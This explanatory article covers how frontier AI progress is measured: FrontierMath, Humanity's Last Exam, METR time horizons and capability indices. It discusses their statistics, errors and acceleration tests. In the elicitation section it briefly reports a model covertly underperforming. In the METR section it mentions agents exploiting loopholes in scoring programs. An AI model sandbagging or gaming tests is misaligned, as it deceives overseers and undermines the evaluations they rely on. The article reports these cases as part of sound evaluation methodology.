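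OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. In the first version, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems but only 5 of the 28 shared ones. Training on the shared problems would probably have produced the opposite pattern, though the two groups may differ in difficulty.

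Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is broader. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gathered its questions from nearly 1,000 experts in dozens of subjects and offered a $500,000 prize pool. The exam has 2,500 public questions, and the organizers hold back a private set to check whether models have merely adapted to the public one. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and 14 percent require the model to read a diagram or figure. Another language model compares each answer with the key. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the official leaderboard, warns that different judge models may disagree on borderline cases, such as how precise a number has to be.

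Neither FrontierMath nor HLE has a simple human score for comparison. Epoch AI instead estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and that the hardest take days. A group's average score on HLE would depend mostly on which subjects its members had studied. Human results are easier to interpret on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Experts with doctorates get 65 percent right and skilled non-experts with web access get 34 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*.

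### Why the first scores are low

HLE's organizers put each submitted question to several leading models before any reviewer saw it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed, and reviewers with graduate degrees chose from those. *Humanity’s Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model tested on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0 percent.

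That figure is a poor measure of how much expert knowledge models had in early 2025, because the exam consists only of submissions that passed the filter. Roughly four fifths had failed it, mostly because at least one model could answer them.

An invented example shows the effect on later scores. A model has a 90 percent chance of answering each of 50 easy questions correctly and a 10 percent chance on each of 50 hard ones, so its expected score is 50 percent. The organizers test it once and remove the questions it gets right. On average, 5 easy questions and 45 hard ones remain, and the same model would get 9 of these 50 right on a second test. Its successor has the same chance on each easy question but a 50 percent chance on each hard one.

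| | All 100 questions | The 50 that survive the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 50% | 18% |
| Next model | 70% | 54% |
| Gain | 20 points | 36 points |

The filter lowers the first score and makes the rise steeper, although the models are the same in both columns. This must account for part of HLE's rapid climb.

For *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for the hardest suitable problems they could devise and did not remove those that AI could solve. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 in the benchmark's first evaluation. Astra is a far newer model than o1, so HLE's filter explains only part of the gap between this score and o1's 8 percent on HLE.

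Some organizers filter a benchmark's problems after its release. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, another physics benchmark, for its index of model ability. It left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 scores 71 percent on the full benchmark and 50 percent on the subset.

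### Tools, computing budget and attempts

Web search lets a model look up formulas it would otherwise have to recall, and running code makes mistakes in long calculations less likely. Chandra and colleagues tested every agent with and without web search, and allowed it to run code in both tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with search and 46 without, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved 21 with search and 26 without, largely because an early sign error in the run with search spread through a group of linked problems. Chandra and colleagues infer from the small differences that leading models have memorized much of the physics literature. Search might matter more in a subject with obscure facts.

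The computing budget is harder to see in a published score. Epoch AI's standard FrontierMath test makes a model submit an answer once it passes 660,000 tokens and stops it after 1,000,000. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, a record at the time. The system used its own tools and had no limit on tokens or calls to the underlying model. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, so the developers never saw them. The test was fair, but the score reflects a much larger computing budget than earlier models had.

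The same issue had come up earlier with OpenAI's o3-mini. The post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argued that the model's high FrontierMath score was misleading because it did worse on other mathematics. Elliot Glazer, lead author of the FrontierMath paper, replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could. He also said that the model had used the extra time to catch its own errors and backtrack. The post's writer accepted the point but still suspected that the main cause of the gap was FrontierMath's restriction to problems with short, checkable answers.

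Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget and attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because automated runs kept timing out. The model scored 31 percent on Tier 4, where the previous record was 19 percent. If Epoch AI had counted the timeouts as wrong answers, it would have missed some of that gain. In *TheoPhysEval*, Claude Opus 5.5 failed one problem with web search because it repeatedly hit its output limit, then solved it without search.

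A success shows that a model can do a task under the stated conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better setup. If developers also get better each year at drawing out a model's abilities, rising scores reflect both their progress and the model's. More effort by the tester may not always help, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some work.

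The number of attempts has its own notation. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try, and pass@*k* is the share for which at least one of *k* tries is right. Testers often run more attempts than *k* to reduce noise. If a model makes *n* attempts at a question and *c* are correct, the estimate for that question is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. One success in five attempts gives a pass@1 of 20 percent. Of the ten possible pairs of attempts, four include the success, so pass@2 is 40 percent.

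Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems, or 13 percent, in each of two runs. It solved 8 different problems across the two runs, for a pass@2 of 17 percent. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved about 11 in two independent runs. The actual gain was smaller because some problems were within the model's ability and most were not.

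Pass@*k* favors the model unless it can recognize its own correct answer, because the grader uses an answer key to find the correct attempt, which a mathematician who receives eight different answers to an open question can't do. Researchers also use the measure to study what training adds to a model, where this objection matters less.

### From 8 percent to 74.2 percent

In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent on HLE with tools. That is about nine times the 8 percent o1 scored less than two years earlier, but the two scores are not directly comparable because o1 had no tools. Test conditions for other HLE scores differ in other ways too.

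| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Full set, no tools |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | Probably text questions only |
| Autumn 2026 | Highest on Scale Labs' leaderboard | 54.8% | All 2,500 public questions, standard prompt |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | HLE-Diamond, no tools |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

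The o3-mini figure comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which gives it as the best score at HLE's release. That seems to contradict the 8 percent in Phan and colleagues' paper. The scores probably differ because o3-mini could not read images and took only the text questions. Artificial Analysis also left out the image questions in its HLE tests, which used 2,158 questions.

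HLE-Diamond is a revised exam of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, and 272 include an image. Artificial Analysis, which reported Claude Opus 5.5's score of 68 percent, says HLE-Diamond scores are not directly comparable with scores on its own text-only version of HLE. The revision removed faulty questions and changed the mix of questions, so the same model could score higher or lower on HLE-Diamond.

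The fairest comparison in the table is between o1 and the top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard, where the testers use one standard prompt. The gain is about 47 points, against 66 for the headline comparison. The 19-point difference can't be attributed to tools alone, because the two later scores come from different models. Some questions were removed from the exam in April 2025, but Scale Labs found that scores hardly changed.

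Search tools could help models on this exam. Its designers tried to prevent this by looking for questions that a model answered correctly only with search, and removing those whose answers were easy to find. But they used the search models of early 2025, and a stronger model may find answers that those could not. The public questions and their answers are also online.

### Errors in the answer key

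A filter that keeps the questions models get wrong also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that 3 percent of the questions submitted to HLE had a wrong official answer, and that no model happened to give that answer. All of these questions would pass the filter. Because only about 19 percent of all submissions passed, the faulty questions would make up about 16 percent of those that reached the reviewers.

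Reviewers removed some errors but apparently not all. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30 percent of HLE's chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, and the exam's own team partly replicated the finding. The Center for AI Safety now offers HLE-Rolling, a version that the organizers keep correcting, for when models reach what Scale Labs calls the original's "noise ceiling". They have also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so scores can fall even as the answer key improves.

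In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. The June version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent of the original 350. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, all scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

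Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025, models had collectively solved 57 percent of FrontierMath problems at least once. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67 percent. In that case, models had already solved most of the solvable problems, and some of those that seemed hardest only seemed so because they were flawed.

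The correction also makes progress in 2026 look more abrupt than it was. The *AI co-mathematician* system scored 48 percent on the original Tier 4 in May. Soon afterwards Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the 50 problems and dropped 7 between the two tests, so the scores are not directly comparable. Progress was still fast, since Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent on Tier 4 at the start of the year.

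GPT-6 Astra's strong performance on *TheoPhysEval* exposed errors in the benchmark's reference solutions. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong than in the final grading. After consulting the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer. They also found that two questions did not fully specify their conventions, so they changed the grading to accept either reading.

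### What 49 out of 50 can establish

Even with a perfect key, 50 questions give only a rough measurement. If a model's true success rate on problems of this kind is *p*, the number it solves out of *n* varies by chance. The usual approximation, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down near 100 percent. For 49 out of 50, it gives a range from 94 to 102 percent. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the result:

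(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, 0.98, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The interval is centered at 94.6 percent with a half-width of 5.1 points, so it runs from 89.5 to 99.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra might fail anywhere from almost none of these problems to about one in ten.

With search, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, which gives an interval of about 81 to 97 percent. The two intervals overlap, but both agents faced the same questions, so the problems on which they differed are more informative. GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that Claude Opus 5.5 did, plus three more. If the two were equally good, each of those three would be equally likely to favor either agent, and all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time, so the test does not establish which is better at physics.

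The interval covers only chance, and it assumes the problems are independent and typical, but several are linked, and the organizers recruited contributors from among the experts they knew. Each agent also had only one run. Sampling error is a minor concern on a larger benchmark such as HLE. Scale Labs reports a margin of 1.94 points on its top score of 54.8 percent, much less than the effect of changing the tools or the questions.

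### When a benchmark stops measuring

Lee uses MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exam questions that featured in the forecasts of 2021 and 2022, to show how benchmarks age. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Two years later, GPT-4.1 scored less than four points higher. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise above 93 percent. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate strong models, and the small recent gains don't show whether progress has slowed.

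Models have also saturated GPQA Diamond, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index in September for that reason. In the same month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Tier 4 has so few problems that this score means missing about one, so even a much better model could solve only about one more.

Epoch AI's successor benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and the program Lean checks the proof. The test therefore needs no answer key and checks the argument itself, although someone could still make a mistake when translating a problem into Lean. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026, after AI had already settled other open questions in mathematics. Like HLE, the set excludes problems that earlier models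 could solve, so its first scores will also be low.

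## Measuring the length of task AI can complete

A FrontierMath score cannot exceed 100 percent, and it does not show how much more ability the last few points take than the first few. METR tries to avoid both problems with its time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Hours have no upper limit, so it makes sense to ask how often the figure doubles. But the measure needs tasks long enough that the best models fail them, and METR has been running short of them.

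### From timed people to a time horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to finish as fast as they can (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

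METR then combines the times from successful attempts at each task using a geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the task's human time is 2 hours, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5. METR has no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians.

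METR tests the model as an agent. Staff first try out tools and prompts on a small practice set, then run the model on every task in the main set, usually six to eight times each. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a loophole in the scoring program.

The last step is to fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success, *P*, on a task of any length:

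*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as the horizon, the difference between the logarithms is zero, exp(0) is 1, and *P* is one half. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *b* that make the model's passes and fails most probable. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 1 hour to 2 counts the same as going from 10 hours to 20.

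Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and an invented slope of 0.6. For *P* to be 80 percent, the exponential term must equal one quarter, so *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task length is 27 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 5.4 hours. The same calculation works for other success rates.

| Success rate | Task length in human time |
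|---|---|
| 99% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 20% | 134 hours |

The top and bottom rows show the curve's predictions, which METR could not easily check. METR does not report 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 80 percent horizon also depends on the whole curve rather than being measured independently. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters, so a model's extra successes on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80 percent horizon.

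### What a 27-hour horizon means

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the task would take a human, which is used as a measure of its difficulty. People often misread it as how long the model can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The model can fail tasks shorter than its horizon. In the invented example, it fails one in five tasks that are 5.4 hours long. These failures are concentrated in particular tasks, so retrying a failed task often doesn't help. On tasks close to its horizon, between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models in their data. When a model attempted a task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83 percent of cases,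 compared with about 60 percent if each attempt had been an independent draw from the fitted curve.

The human times are also based on people who are new to the job. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. A 27-hour task may therefore take an experienced employee much less than 27 hours. The task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

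### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, left the trend since 2019 unchanged, partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023. But it put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, and both changes made the trend since 2023 steeper.

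In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time for tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse when METR tested them on work that requires more judgment, according to Newsroom America.

If a horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
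| January 2026, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold.

The November result also tests the trend METR published in March 2025. The horizon grew from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months, which is about 4.8 doublings, or one every four months and a little over. If it had followed METR's trend of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about 7 hours. The four-month rate that METR had mentioned as a possibility would have given 32 hours. The 1-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, but the gap between 7 hours and 27 is too large for that alone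 to explain, especially as the new tasks were probably harder.

The November doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for models since 2024, but the tasks changed, so the difference is not evidence of either a further speed-up or a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after the January revision, argued that reinforcement learning had produced the fast growth but would soon use too much of companies' computing budgets to keep scaling up. It estimated that growth would most likely slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to the seven-month rate. There was little sign of this by November 2026, though a doubling time fitted to several years of models would be slow to show it.

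### How uncertain the hours are

The number of hours is much less certain than a figure like "27" suggests. Most of the detailed evidence concerns Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour estimate. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and runs from its data and refitting the curve to each sample. The interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours because the model passed many of the longest tasks, leaving little data on where its success rate falls off. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12 hours literally. METR later warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using.

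In March 2026, Alexander Barry studied the other sources of error for METR, including the times humans need to complete tasks, which were only estimates for most of the longest tasks. Barry compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and concluded that about 80 percent of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For experts' estimates, the factor is four. Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. That would inflate the time horizons of the strongest models.

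To estimate how much random error in the human times inflates the horizon, Barry added more error, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25 to 40 percent lower, depending on which tasks were included. The method is rough, because adding the same amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. In a simpler check, counting every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15 percent, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated times can't explain the long horizons.

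A model's 50 percent horizon can fall when its results improve, because of the shape of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that a person can do in minutes. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the best fit is a flatter curve, which reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

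| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 h |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

The alternative estimates are all lower than METR's but inside its interval. Some errors, however, make METR's estimate too low. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked on a task for hours and failed. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

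The large drop when Barry left out the public tasks is relevant to the accusation that companies can game the measure. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) warned that a company that knows what kinds of work METR tests could train its model on those kinds of work and gain a longer horizon without a wider improvement. Problem statements and solutions for about 15 percent of the tasks are public, with a request not to train on them, and Anthropic told METR that it had not. Nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's advantage over its predecessor on the public tasks came from a few machine-learning problems where the goal is to write the fastest or most accurate program, and it does well on such problems elsewhere. Barry thought the drop mostly showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

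For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50 percent horizon by only 5 to 10 percent, which is good evidence that the models had not simply memorized the solutions. Companies may still have trained them heavily on similar work, which would raise their scores on the private tasks as well. Such training does make a model better at software, so the horizon would still be a fair measure of that skill, but it would be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at anything else.

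Longer tasks would narrow the intervals, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to 32, the length of those tasks, in about four weeks.

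### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

Many of these errors affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. This is why ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found doubling times much more stable than horizons.

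An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, METR would have underestimated the horizons of recent models, and the true growth would be faster than it reports.

A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the exponential trend also appears with many curves other than the one METR fits to each model. METR's tasks are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of how long they take humans, and models' overall scores have risen at a fairly steady rate, so the length of task models can complete has grown exponentially.

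Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but may be unable to show how many times better, which any claim about the speed of progress requires. Expressing scores in hours answers this objection only if doubling the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by about the same amount, for short and long tasks alike.

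Nguyen and Fithian tested whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI from which models had passed it, and compared this with human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, so METR's graph probably exaggerates how much ability models gained over that range. Growth since early 2025 has been at horizons above 30 minutes, where human time is a better guide to difficulty.

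Their analysis supports the trend in another way. They estimated each model's general ability directly, without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows whether the relationship between time and difficulty stays the same beyond 30 hours, where the next results will fall.

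The doubling time is more sensitive to what METR decides to measure. The new tasks of January 2026 cut it by about a fifth for models released since 2023, and changing the definition of the horizon has a much larger effect. People, like models, fail long tasks more often than short ones, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than the people METR timed. The horizon doubled every 1.9 months by that definition, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 percent horizon over the same period. The success rates of the model and of people both fall as tasks get longer, and the new horizon is the point where the two curves cross. If the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model can move that point a long way. METR's fixed threshold is less affected by this, so it is better for tracking growth.

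It is harder to say whether the trend holds outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at scientific questions, self-driving, computer use and other areas, and found a similar trend overall, though the data for any one benchmark were noisy. Nathan Witkin, who had attacked the original measure in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, replied in a comment on Transformer's site that many of the other benchmarks also use guessed human times, that their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that AI companies train hard for all of them. Agreement between measures that share the same faults is only weak evidence for the trend. He has a point, particularly about the absolute length of the horizons, which METR expects to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

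Despite these criticisms, the evidence still supports the claim that horizons on software tasks with checkable results have grown exponentially, and have recently doubled every three to four months. The best model's horizon of 27 hours is only a rough estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Predictions that extend the trend are less well supported than either claim. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's January data, which matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Even if growth stays exponential, a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would become about 270 hours a year later at the recent rate, but about 90 hours if growth returned to a doubling every seven months.

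## Combining benchmarks to test whether progress has sped up

METR's time horizons come from a few hundred tasks, mostly in software, and their growth rate changes when METR changes the tasks. Another way to look for acceleration is to combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one number for its general ability. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. For example, OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0 percent on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. A chain of overlapping benchmarks can cover a far wider range.

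### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method assigns each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope of the curve depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallower curve.

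Suppose three models appear a year apart. Model A takes only an easy test, model B takes both the easy test and a hard one, and model C takes only the hard one. The easy test sets the units, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The hard test's slope is also assumed to be 1.

| Model | Year | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | | 0 |
| B | 1 | 88% | 12% | 2 |
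| C | 2 | | 50% | 4 |

Model A scored 50 percent on the easy test, so its ability is 0. Model B scored 88 percent on the same test, and the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, so its ability is about 2. B scored 12 percent on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty about 2 units above B's ability, at about 4. Model C scored 50 percent on the hard test, so its ability is also about 4. A and C never took the same test, but the formula predicts that C would score about 98 percent on the easy one and A about 2 percent on the hard one.

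The steady rise of 2 units a year in this example depends on the slope assumed for the hard test. If that slope is 0.5, model B's ability is 4 units below the test's difficulty, model C's ability is 6, and progress doubles in the second year. If the slope is 2, model C's ability is 3 and progress halves. The scores are the same in all three cases. Estimating the slope would require at least one more model tested on both benchmarks.

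Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which gave them far more overlap to work with. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. In the data accompanying Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of GPT-5 mini has an index of about 142. It scores 78 percent on a mock high-school mathematics contest and 19 percent on FrontierMath.

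In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the index. When Epoch AI launched it, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A steady rise in the index therefore means exponential growth in time horizons, and a steeper rise means a shorter doubling time.

The weakest assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. As with time horizons, training aimed at the tested skills can raise the index faster than it raises general ability.

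### Looking for a break in the trend

To test for acceleration, researchers fit one straight line to the best models' index scores over time, then fit two lines that meet at a break, choosing the break date that gives the best fit. They measure acceleration by dividing the later slope by the earlier one, so going from 10 points a year to 20 is an acceleration of 2. But two lines always fit at least as well as one, since they can have the same slope, and noise in the scores will nearly always make some break appear to improve the fit.

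Ho and colleagues used simulated data to measure how often this test misleads. When they doubled the pace of progress, the test usually detected the change within two or three months. When they left the pace unchanged, it still indicated an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and up to 54 percent under some conditions. If the chance of an acceleration were 50 percent before the test, and the test never missed a real one, a positive result would raise the probability to only 1/(1 + 0.38), or about 72 percent.

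On real data, the test placed a break in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year afterwards, on the paper's original scale. The later rate was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. The result fits METR's early suggestion that time horizons had begun to grow faster in 2024.

Testing each curve on scores it was not fitted to guards better against false alarms. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves this way, ranging from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier models' scores, checked its predictions mainly over the following six months, then added the next result and repeated.

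Three of the four measures tested showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index itself, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in ability, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the data do not give a precise growth rate.

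The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and they share some models and tests, so they are not independent confirmations. They are good evidence that progress on verifiable tasks sped up in 2024, but provide little evidence about other work.

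### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has its own version of the index, called AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have been scored on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. The invented example has the same weakness, since only model B connected the two tests.

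From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR conducted about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

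METR published the results on November 5. It compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment on well-specified tasks | About 2 |

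If the main estimate is right, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the index scores alone do not establish whether progress has sped up.

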